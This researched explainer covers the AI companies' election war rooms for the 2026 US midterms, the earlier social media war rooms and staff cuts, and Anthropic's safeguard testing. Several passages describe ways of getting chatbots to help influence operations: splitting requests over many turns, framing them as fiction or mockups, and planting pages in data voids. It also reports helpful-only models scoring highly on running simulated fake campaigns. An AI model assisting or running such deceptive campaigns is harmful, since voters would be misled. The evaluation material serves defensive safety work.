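# The OpenAI and Anthropic election war rooms in the 2026 US midterms

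## What the war rooms were for

An election war room is a temporary team, drawn from several departments of a company, that watches for election abuse and can act on it at once. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, each ran one in the days around the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Neither company had set one up before, according to 陈 (2026), *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, in the Chinese news outlet The Paper. OpenAI formally called its war room the Election Operations Center and planned to keep it open until officials had counted every vote, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). The staff's job was to catch abuse of their own company's products early enough to do something about it.

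Midterm elections fall halfway through a US president's four-year term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governorships. The 2026 midterms would decide whether Donald Trump's Republicans kept control of Congress. The result also mattered to the AI companies, because the Democratic congressman Greg Casar had said his party would haul AI chief executives before Congress if it won the House (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

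Chatbots have no public feed, so their answers spread only when users share them. A chatbot maker might still want an election war room for two reasons. First, people who want to deceive voters can ask a chatbot for a fake photograph of a ballot box, or for two hundred comments in the voices of two hundred invented people. Second, voters use chatbots as a source of information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lists practical questions people ask ChatGPT, including how to register, where to vote and what deadlines apply. Anthropic argues in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that models which answer such questions accurately and impartially can help the democratic process.

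Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, told Politico, in remarks that WPXI repeated, that OpenAI wanted to help users get reliable voting information and to combat misuse of its tools. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) describes the aim as stopping the models from acting in a rogue way and stopping people from using them in ways that break OpenAI's terms. Those terms include the usage policy, a company's published rules on what people may do with its AI products. Trust and safety staff at technology companies write and enforce such rules as part of their everyday work, and the war room was a temporary way to do that work faster.

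### How many voters ask a chatbot

ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot in the United States. According to Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections*, 44% of US adults use it, and about half use a chatbot of some kind, up from a third in 2024. But when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, only 13% said they got news from chatbots.

The share is smaller still for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the coming vote. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, the figure was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those who used chatbots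 this way, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted help deciding whom to vote for. Forty percent also asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, or roughly 3% of all adults. The figures on what users wanted are based on only 427 people, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

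Other pollsters got higher numbers earlier in the year, mostly because they asked a different question. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of 1,892 registered voters said in May that they planned to seek political information from chatbots. A Rainey Center poll, reported in Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, found that about one in five voters had used AI to learn about politics or decide a vote, or might do so in future. Without those who only might, the figure is 9%, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter whose author worked on the poll. That is close to Pew's 8%, which is probably the most reliable figure because Pew had the largest sample, asked about present use and did so within a month of the vote.

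Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of the 1,000 US adults surveyed said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help pick a candidate. But David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that before a local school board election he had uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked an AI model which candidate matched him best. Rand thinks the models persuade people because they supply facts, or what look like facts, and explain them clearly.

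These figures leave out people who see AI answers without looking for them. States United notes that 60 percent of US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which about two in five voters had already received election details that way. The best-known summaries are Google's, so neither war room could do anything about them.

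### Four dangers

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, June 2026) described the risks that better AI models had brought to the election. People could hardly tell AI images from genuine ones. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might make deceptive campaigns very cheap to run. There were also fears of cyberattacks on campaigns and election systems. A more mundane problem is that chatbots sometimes give voters the wrong date.

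A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to pass for a record of something real. Xinhua described several AI-made advertisements from the 2026 races. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." A third showed James Fishback, who ran in Florida's Republican primary for governor, at a party where Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Few viewers will have mistaken the party scene for real footage, so by the strict definition it is closer to a cartoon than to a deepfake. The scene with Clinton is easier to mistake for a real one.

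Deepfakes can mislead voters without showing a politician. A realistic fake picture of a very long line outside a polling place could persuade people to stay home, and it would be hard to disprove before the polls closed. OpenAI had this case in mind when it adopted image stylization, which means answering certain election image requests with a cartoon-like picture instead of a photorealistic one.

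An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or an election through false identities, fabricated content or faked popularity. The standard example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that had to pay people to write posts for the social media accounts it ran under the names of invented Americans during the 2016 presidential election. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua that an operation of a quality nobody could have managed in 2016 now costs very little. She added that an operator can keep changing a post slightly until some version gets past a platform's moderators, and chatbots are good at endless rewording.

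Influence operations can also target the chatbots. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, has shown how hostile actors can shift chatbots' answers by exploiting data voids, topics with so little reliable information that false claims can dominate search results. A legal version of this practice is already a small industry. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer, an elections policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, described campaigns that arrange their material so that AI models will pick it up when they search the web. Someone who plants false pages for the same purpose can get ChatGPT or Claude to repeat false claims to voters without ever opening an account with OpenAI or Anthropic.

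The worry about cyberattacks also goes back to 2016, when Russia tried to get into certain election-related systems. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute at New York University, recalled this in an interview with Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). By 2026, AI models had become more skilled. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was reported to find software flaws that very experienced human experts would miss. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) treats this as a heightened threat to elections, but not a new kind.

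Defenders can use the same skill to find the flaws first. In May OpenAI offered its cybersecurity products to registered makers of voting systems, and it was briefing the national associations of state election officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). State and local governments run American elections. Norden told Hendrix that election officials no longer got the training and free services that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to provide. Many would not accept federal help now even if it came back, he said, because they no longer trusted the source. He still thought security had improved a great deal over two decades.

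Chatbots can give wrong answers about when, where and how to vote without anyone attacking them. The day before the election, McQue reported in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. According to a summary of the NPR story in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude overstated how long people had to register when they asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district. A voter who trusted that answer could have registered too late. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

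Older models made stranger mistakes. In early 2024, researchers got an answer from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message through a nonexistent service called "Vote by Text," PBS reported. A deadline that is a few days off is harder to spot than an invented service because it looks like a correct one. There are many chances for such errors because deadlines, mail-ballot procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change from one election to the next, as States United explains.

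### What an AI company can and cannot see

When somebody uses ChatGPT or Claude through the company's own service, the model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can examine the prompt (the text the user types), the output and the user's account. It cannot have people read millions of conversations, so it runs classifiers, automated programs that sort requests or outputs into likely violations and ordinary use. If the flagged material looks coordinated, a threat intelligence team investigates and traces the abuse to the accounts and groups responsible.

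Suppose a user asks for forty comments on a Senate race, each in the voice of a different Ohio resident, such as a retired nurse. The AI company can see the request and all forty comments together. If the user posts them from separate accounts, a social media company would have to work out from the accounts' behavior, such as when they were opened or how often they post together, that one person controls them all.

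Once the user posts the comments on social media, the social media company can count who saw and shared each one, and it can take the accounts down. The AI company cannot tell from its own logs whether the user ever posted the comments or only wanted them for a class on propaganda. Single requests are especially hard to judge. For example, a county clerk designing a leaflet and someone trying to keep voters at home might both ask for a picture of a crowd outside a polling station.

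The companies can't directly see how far material made with their models spreads, which limits what they can claim. Around the November 2024 presidential election, OpenAI reported that it had seen no evidence that influence operations targeting the US election had gone viral or built lasting audiences by using its models. OpenAI was well placed to know whether people had used its models to draft material for these operations. But audiences form on other companies' platforms, so to measure them OpenAI has to look at public posts or get help from the platforms.

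Open-weight models leave a larger gap. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machine. The prompts never reach the developer, OpenAI or Anthropic, and there is no account to suspend. If Anthropic bans an operator from Claude, the operator can switch to an open-weight model the same day, perhaps with somewhat worse results.

A partial remedy is a provenance marker, which is a signal attached to a file, such as a hidden watermark or signed metadata, that shows whether AI made it. OpenAI uses both kinds for images, according to Campaigns & Elections. A social media company that finds the marker learns something about how the picture was made that it would otherwise have to guess. Markers help only when the tool adds them, and a person who runs an open-weight image model at home has no reason to add one.

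## Election war rooms at social media companies, and the cuts that followed, 2018 to 2026

Social media companies ran election war rooms years before the chatbot makers did. Newton (2026) called the practice "an old playbook" in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. It began at Facebook, which opened a war room at its Menlo Park, California, headquarters in September 2018, before elections in Brazil and the United States.

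### Facebook's war room

Facebook's leaders at first dismissed the idea that their service could affect an election. Days after Donald Trump won in 2016, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called it "pretty crazy" to think that made-up news stories on Facebook had influenced the result, according to WHYY's *Facebook’s election ‘war room’ takes aim at fake information* (2018), an Associated Press report. In 2017 the company found that Russia had run a coordinated misinformation campaign on the site, according to South China Morning Post's *Facebook ‘delighted’ by war room response to fight fake news*. Criticism grew in Congress, and Zuckerberg made fixing Facebook his personal challenge for 2018.

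Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran Facebook's work on elections, wrote in *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time* (2018) that the company's war room held more than two dozen people from the threat intelligence, data science, software engineering, research, community operations and legal teams. They represented more than 20,000 people who worked on safety and security across the company, most of them contractors. Dashboards showed attempts to keep people from voting, jumps in spam, possible foreign interference and user reports of posts that broke the rules. The staff also watched the news and other social networks, and they had rehearsed likely threats.

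Facebook put everyone in one room so that they could act faster. On 7 October 2018, as polls closed in the first round of Brazil's presidential election, the staff noticed a surge in user reports of hate speech. Data scientists found that the posts targeted people in the poorer Northeast, the only region the left-wing candidate had carried. Policy experts decided that the posts broke Facebook's rules on inciting violence, and an operations representative made sure they were removed. Facebook said this took two hours and might otherwise have taken several days. A false post saying that protests had delayed the election from 7 to 8 October was also starting to go viral when Facebook removed it, in under an hour. Other versions were gone within two hours.

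Facebook picked these examples itself. Chakrabarti also admitted that "bugs" had stopped the company from taking some actions against manipulation in the same round of voting, and would not say which ones. The South China Morning Post noted that Brazil was still overrun with misinformation, much of it on Facebook's own services. Stories that fact-checkers had stopped on the main site kept circulating on WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging app, where encryption made monitoring nearly impossible. Facebook also credited the war room and its other patrolling with removing 1.3 billion fake accounts over the previous year, but the room had been open for only a few weeks of that year and can't have contributed much to the total.

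In mid-October Facebook invited reporters to tour the room. They saw a "War Room" sign taped to a locked door, Brazilian and American flags, and workers who could leave only to use the bathroom or fetch food. Facebook did not let them study the screens and told them not to mention some of the equipment. Robert Hackett, a columnist at Fortune (2018), wrote that it seemed "like a PR stunt." He noted that one executive praised face-to-face work while another said Twitter and Reddit had no seats in the room because companies collaborated more easily online. But he conceded that the room made hidden work more tangible for employees, regulators and the public.

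Molly McKew, a researcher on information warfare, told the Associated Press that outsiders could not tell whether Facebook's war room helped or was just a "temporary conference room with a bunch of computer monitors in it." She and Hackett objected that Facebook had put the room on display without giving anyone a way to judge it, but neither showed that it had failed.

Katie Harbath, Facebook's director of global politics, said before the US midterms that the war room would probably become permanent. Soon after the vote, Bloomberg reported that Facebook had disbanded it. Facebook replied that it had never meant the room to be permanent, according to The Hill's *Facebook says ‘war room’ meant to be temporary*. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote that the effort would be "expanded, not disbanded," Gadgets 360 reported. A separate, permanent "strategic response" team handled urgent problems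 between elections. Even in 2018, Facebook's defense depended partly on tips from the government. Before the midterms, the strategic response team had coordinated the company's response to an FBI tip about possible Russian activity, according to a Bloomberg passage in Talking Points Memo's *Facebook’s Potemkin Everything*.

### The 2024 accord

By 2024 anyone could make a convincing fake picture or voice recording with AI. In response, twenty technology companies signed a joint promise to combat deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. They signed it on 16 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. According to the conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, the list of signatories later grew to 27 and included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X.

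The accord covered AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively faked the appearance, voice or actions of candidates and election officials, or that gave voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The signatories made eight commitments. They would develop technology to reduce the risks, assess their own models, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms and "appropriately address" what they found. They would cooperate across the industry, tell the public what they were doing, work with outside experts and support public education.

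The same day, the media advocacy group Free Press called the pledges "empty promises" in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). The accord was voluntary and committed the companies only to "reasonable precautions," according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The Brennan Center objected that the accord left out text. The accord therefore covered a fake recording of a candidate but not two hundred comments invented by a chatbot. The Brennan Center also pointed out that Meta and Stability AI had signed while still giving away unsecured open-weight models. Three months later, policymakers and researchers told CyberScoop that they had not seen enough concrete action.

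OpenAI already had a cross-department election team that year, with staff from safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy, nearly the same mix as in Facebook's room. Its usage policy barred people from building campaign applications, chatbots that posed as candidates and tools that discouraged voting. In the month before the US vote, about one million ChatGPT answers referred people to CanIVote.org, a voting information site. On election day and the day after, about two million referred people to news sources such as the Associated Press for results. OpenAI also estimated that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. Some users presumably tried several times, and many may have wanted the images as a joke, so the figure doesn't show how many people were trying to mislead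 voters.

Anthropic had less to police because Claude produced only text. Its usage policy prohibited campaigning as well as election interference, and in May 2024 it added rules on influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported more than a dozen rounds of testing with outside policy experts, daily tests of Claude's answers to false narratives during the US election period, and about 100 enforcement actions worldwide, from warnings to bans. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use over the year and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

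The mistake Anthropic described at most length came from Claude's outdated training data, not from abuse. Claude had no information about the snap election France called in the summer, because its training data ended in April. Anthropic changed Claude's instructions and added a banner so that users would know how old its information was. It also used Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics, to study how people used Claude around the US vote. In about two thirds of election conversations, users asked for explanation or analysis of politics, policies or political data. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called the tool valuable but regretted that Anthropic had not used it for elections sooner.

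Both sets of figures came from the companies, and the accord gave nobody the right to check them. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) looked at what signatories had reported in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website, and in answer to the Brennan Center's own questions. Although 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half reported on the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. The companies' responses addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average. Six companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, responded all three times.

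The Brennan Center based its ratings on the companies' own accounts and did not verify them. It said outsiders often could not verify them, because the accord provided for no independent audits and set no common measures of progress. A company that had done less than another could therefore score higher by writing a more detailed letter.

### Cuts at X and Meta

Some of the companies that signed in Munich had already let go many of the people they would need to keep their promises. Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022. In January 2023 the company cut workers on the teams that handled misinformation policy, appeals and state media, according to Fortune (2023). Ella Irwin, its head of trust and safety, confirmed that the company had cut several people but disputed some of the areas reported to be affected.

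Australia's eSafety Commissioner used its legal powers to get exact staffing figures from X. Its *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* found that X had cut its trust and safety staff by a third since the purchase, its directly employed moderators by more than half, and its public policy staff by almost 80%. The number of safety engineers, who build and maintain the detection systems, fell from 279 to 55 by May 2023, according to Information Age. NDTV reported that 1,213 trust and safety workers, including contractors, had left in total.

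Meta, which owns Facebook, cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced about 10,000 more cuts in March 2023. Those totals cover the whole company, so they do not show how many trust and safety workers left. In September 2024, Meta listed fact-checkers among its protections in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). When they rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people and attached an explanation. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections.

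In November 2026 Steven Lee Myers reported in The New York Times that experts thought the industry's cuts to trust and safety staff had raised the risk to elections. Australia's eSafety Commissioner had made a similar argument about online hate in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), saying that, in its eight years of experience, companies with few trust and safety staff may be less able to respond. On 20 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats in Congress wanted both social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards.

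The companies' first reply is that software can do much of the work. Irwin told Reuters in December 2022 that Twitter was relying more on automation and less on manual review. For some tasks this is right, since no staff could remove 1.3 billion fake accounts by hand. But in both of Facebook's Brazilian cases, software flagged the problem and people then had to decide what the posts meant and whether they broke a rule. Automation had improved a great deal by 2026, and a modern language model could probably have made a fair first guess about the false election date. People still have to build and correct such systems, so X's loss of four fifths of its safety engineers is harder to defend than its loss of moderators.

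Defenders of the cuts also say that the old moderation went too far. Their best-known example is Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, later called the decision a mistake. When Zuckerberg ended US fact-checking, he said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta's systems had removed too many harmless posts. He accepted that Meta would now catch less of the harmful material. On this view, fewer wrongful removals justify some increase in deception, so evidence that deception had risen would not settle whether the cuts were right.

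### Cuts to federal election work

The federal government also built up its election defenses after 2016. In 2017 the outgoing Obama administration designated elections as critical infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then spent years building relationships with local election officials, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. The government began to pull back before Trump returned to office. CISA responded to both domestic and foreign election falsehoods in 2020, but by 2024 it was concentrating on foreign ones. Lawfare attributed the wider federal pullback to pressure from House Republicans and state governments.

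Much larger cuts followed in 2025. The Trump administration ended federal funding for the EI-ISAC, a center that gave election offices security tools and advice, according to OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026). OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reported that in September CISA told California it would leave a task force that supported county election offices. By August 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce, according to PBS. The reporter Jen Fifield told PBS she had counted about 75 or more people who had worked on elections at the Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies and had resigned, been forced out or seen their units dismantled.

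The cuts also reached the offices that tracked foreign propaganda. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, set up in 2022 to coordinate the spy agencies' work on foreign influence and disinformation, lost most of its role. A joint election group of the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command was still dormant in spring 2026, according to a CNN report on KVIA, though the agency said it had named an election lead. That year's annual intelligence assessment of threats to the United States was the first in nearly a decade that did not describe foreign threats to elections, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026).

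The agencies denied that they had stopped helping. A spokesperson for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Defense One (2026) that its briefings were comparable to those in earlier election years. CISA told Votebeat (2026) that it had "refocused on its core mission" and that any claim it was not communicating with state and local partners was false. Votebeat asked which services CISA still provided and got no immediate answer.

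States found substitutes for most of what they lost. In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said that private companies now ran the state's security tests and practice exercises, but that intelligence briefings were much harder to replace because nobody sells them. When the federal government offered new help in August, Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, told CNN it was "too late." Geoff Hale, a former CISA election official, estimated the gap in information at 14 to 18 months.

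*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 14 October that sources saw cooperation weakening between the federal government and its state and industry partners, just as AI gave foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages. Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). US intelligence officials were still tracking efforts by Russia, China and Iran, so the problem, by this account, was more in passing on information than in collecting it.

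That loss matters to OpenAI and Anthropic for the same reason the FBI's tip mattered to Facebook. A company can see that a group of accounts behaves oddly, but an intelligence agency may know who pays the people behind them. Without such tips, the company has to find every operation using only its own data.

Defenders of the federal pullback argue that officials had pressured platforms to take down lawful speech. Missouri and Louisiana sued over the alleged pressure, and in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had gone too far. This argument applies to requests to remove Americans' posts, but it is a much weaker reason to stop warning a county clerk or a company about Russian hackers.

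### Whether fewer staff meant more deception

Nobody has shown that the staff cuts increased election deception, and it would be hard to show with the available evidence. At X, Musk restored thousands of banned accounts around the time he cut the safety teams. Julie Inman Grant, the Australian commissioner, called the combination a "perfect storm" for harmful content. If harm on X did rise, the restored accounts might explain it just as well as the staff cuts.

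Amnesty International tested Meta's defenses more directly in 2026. Its researchers prepared 15 Facebook ads about Brazil's election, 14 with disinformation based on stories then circulating and one neutral. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) concluded that Meta had failed to catch election disinformation in the ads. The experiment shows a weakness in Meta's ad review, but not that the review had got worse, because Amnesty had no matching test from before the layoffs. Misinformation had also spread widely in Brazil in 2018, when Facebook had a war room and 20,000 safety workers.

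The 2024 elections give the skeptics some support. They took place after X's cuts, and the Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of any major election. But disinformation can deceive many people without changing who wins, and the Brennan Center still considered the threat serious.

Counts of exposed influence operations are not much help either. Trust and safety teams and government analysts find most of these operations, so when there are fewer staff looking, the count may fall even if the true number is rising.

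## The safeguards the two companies built, March to October 2026

On 16 March, Senator Mark Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, wrote to the chief executives of AI developers, makers of editing software and social media companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to seek new promises from them. He reminded them that before the 2024 elections, Russian-linked actors had used manipulated media to smear a vice-presidential candidate, and somebody had cloned Joe Biden's voice for robocalls that told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Warner thought these deceptions had largely failed to affect the elections, but AI tools had improved enormously since then, and the federal government had pulled back.

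Warner wanted makers of AI tools to attach provenance markers, including prominent visible watermarks, to all media their products create, and to require resellers to do the same through their licenses. He asked them to share their detection methods with social media companies, other developers and news organizations, and to set up rapid-response channels through which journalists and civil society groups could check suspicious files. He also wanted them to give victims of impersonation a way to report it, and to look for impersonation campaigns themselves and warn the victims.

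OpenAI later met some of this. In May it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API (the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products) would carry a hidden watermark as well as signed metadata. Because the watermark also goes onto images that other companies' products make through the API, it does part of what Warner wanted the licenses to do. OpenAI also previewed a public website where anyone, including reporters, can check an image for OpenAI's markers. Its election plan does not mention visible watermarks or a reporting channel for people who have been impersonated.

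Warner's letter was poorly suited to Anthropic. Claude makes no images, video or audio, as Bernard pointed out, so Anthropic had no such media to watermark. Like the drafters of the Munich accord, Warner concentrated on manipulated media and asked little about text, which is what an influence operation would want from Claude.

### How Anthropic tested Claude

Anthropic published its election plan in a post on 24 April. The company's usage policy forbids using Claude for deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political debate, voter fraud, interference with voting systems, or misleading claims about how to vote. Much of the post reports how well Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed those rules in the company's own tests.

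The simplest test consists of 600 single requests, which Anthropic modeled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Claude should decline the half that are harmful, such as a request for election misinformation, and help with the half that are legitimate, such as a request for campaign material. The test includes legitimate requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Opus 4.7 handled all 600 correctly. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or about one mistake. Anthropic did not say whether Sonnet had helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one.

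A perfect score on 300 harmful requests rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. A model that fails on average once in 500 requests would still get a perfect score more than half the time.

People who run influence operations can also spread their requests over several messages. An operator might first ask what worries parents in a swing district, then ask for a post in the voice of one such parent, and then ask for thirty more. Anthropic therefore also ran simulated multi-turn conversations in which the user followed the step-by-step tactics of a real operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of them and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%.

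Those rates look worse because an operator can try again. If every conversation had an independent one-in-ten chance of going wrong, an operator who started seven would have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). With Opus 4.7, the same odds would take eleven or twelve conversations. Real attempts are not independent. An operator can learn from a failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to work, but each attempt also gives Anthropic's classifiers another chance to flag the account. Anthropic says the publicly available models run with extra monitoring and instructions, so the test scores measure only the first layer of defense.

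Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic concluded that even these two would need substantial human direction.

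Another test measured political bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a technical document released with the model in July, describes the method. Anthropic gives Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair take opposing sides, and a second Claude model grades the answers. Claude scores badly if it writes a long essay for one side and a single sentence for the other. In April, Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

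The grader comes from the same family as the model it grades, so it may share that model's blind spots. Anthropic has published the method and the data, so others can repeat the test with a different grader. A high score is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a model could do very well by describing a true claim and a false one at equal length. The grader also records refusals, which make a model look worse. Bernard questioned whether declining to discuss a political topic is a sign of bias, and suggested that the idea came partly from the American right's complaints about censorship. AI companies faced accusations at the time that their models were biased against conservatives. Bernard noticed that Anthropic put bias first in its election plan, and wondered whether the company's bad relations with the Trump administration were the reason.

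The last of the April tests measured whether Claude searches the web when it should. Without a search, Claude has no recent information, as happened with the French snap election in 2024. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, such as who was running, and phrased each in three different ways. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concluded that users asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information." But on 600 questions, those rates leave between 30 and 50 that Claude answered from memory. The test also measured only whether Claude searched, not whether its answers were correct, and Claude can still misreport what it finds or rely on a page that is wrong.

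### The models that people were using by the autumn

Anthropic released several new models between April and the election, and the April scores do not apply to them. The system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives results for five newer models. Anthropic repeated the single-request test and added a harder set of long conversations, in which a simulated user asks for a little more with each turn. Across the twelve scenarios Anthropic wrote, the user's goals include targeting voters by psychological profile, getting code to help clone an elected official's voice, and packaging invented election claims so that they go viral. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times with different personas and lengths, for a total of 120 conversations.

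| Model | Harmful single requests declined | Long conversations handled appropriately, model alone | Long conversations handled appropriately, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Fable 5 | 99.33% | 88% | 91% |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 93% | not available there |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The first two columns of scores show the model without any added instructions, as another company would get it through Anthropic's API. On Claude.ai, the consumer service, Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation. These raised Claude's scores in most other areas that Anthropic tested, such as conversations about suicide, but made no clear difference in the long election conversations, where Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with them. The margins of error are 3 to 6 percentage points, so the table does not show that any of the five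 models is better than the others, or that the newer ones had improved. Opus 5 scored 91%, going wrong in about 11 of the 120 conversations. That score is not comparable with the April figures of 90% and 94%, because the scenarios were different.

Anthropic's policy staff also read the conversations. They found that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at noticing when a harmless-looking request could serve a harmful purpose. When a simulated user asked for tweets in which a set of fictional people reacted to a debate, Opus 5 declined and explained that the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Across the areas they reviewed, the staff found two weaknesses that matter for elections. Opus 5 was more willing to produce objectionable material if the user called it a mockup or a piece of fiction. It also tended to explain itself at length. When it refused one request for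 help with coordinated fake posting, it gave enough detail for the user to learn how social media companies usually detect such posting.

The July document also describes a much tougher version of the test in which a model runs a campaign by itself. The model has to find phone numbers and email addresses, use them to open accounts on several simulated social media platforms, write posts, read the replies and track how the posts do over several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post. In some runs the operator changes the campaign's goal halfway through. Anthropic's two scenarios were a fake grassroots campaign to depress turnout for a candidate and a campaign to inflame divisions between groups of Americans.

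Anthropic ran this test on "helpful-only" models, which have had less of the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. At the highest of three difficulty levels, Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32 for the turnout campaign and 26 for the divisive one. Mythos 5's median scores were 24 and 23.5. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was still "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation." That seems inconsistent with a score of around three quarters of the available points, and Anthropic did not publish what score would have led it to a different conclusion. The missing points may be for essential steps in a campaign. The fully trained versions of the models refused to take part in either scenario.

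On 22 September, six weeks before the vote, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on the election tests, though within the margin of error, and was slightly more even-handed. It did worse than Opus 5 in a separate set of long conversations about influence operations, and its helpful-only version was better than Opus 5's at running a simulated influence campaign. So Anthropic went into the election with a model that was somewhat easier to talk into helping with such a campaign and more capable of running one. Neither change looks dramatic, but both left more for Anthropic's monitoring to catch.

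That monitoring consists of classifiers and a threat intelligence team. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) reports that the team disrupted malicious activity in seven areas, including influence operations, between December 2025 and August 2026, and that it shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

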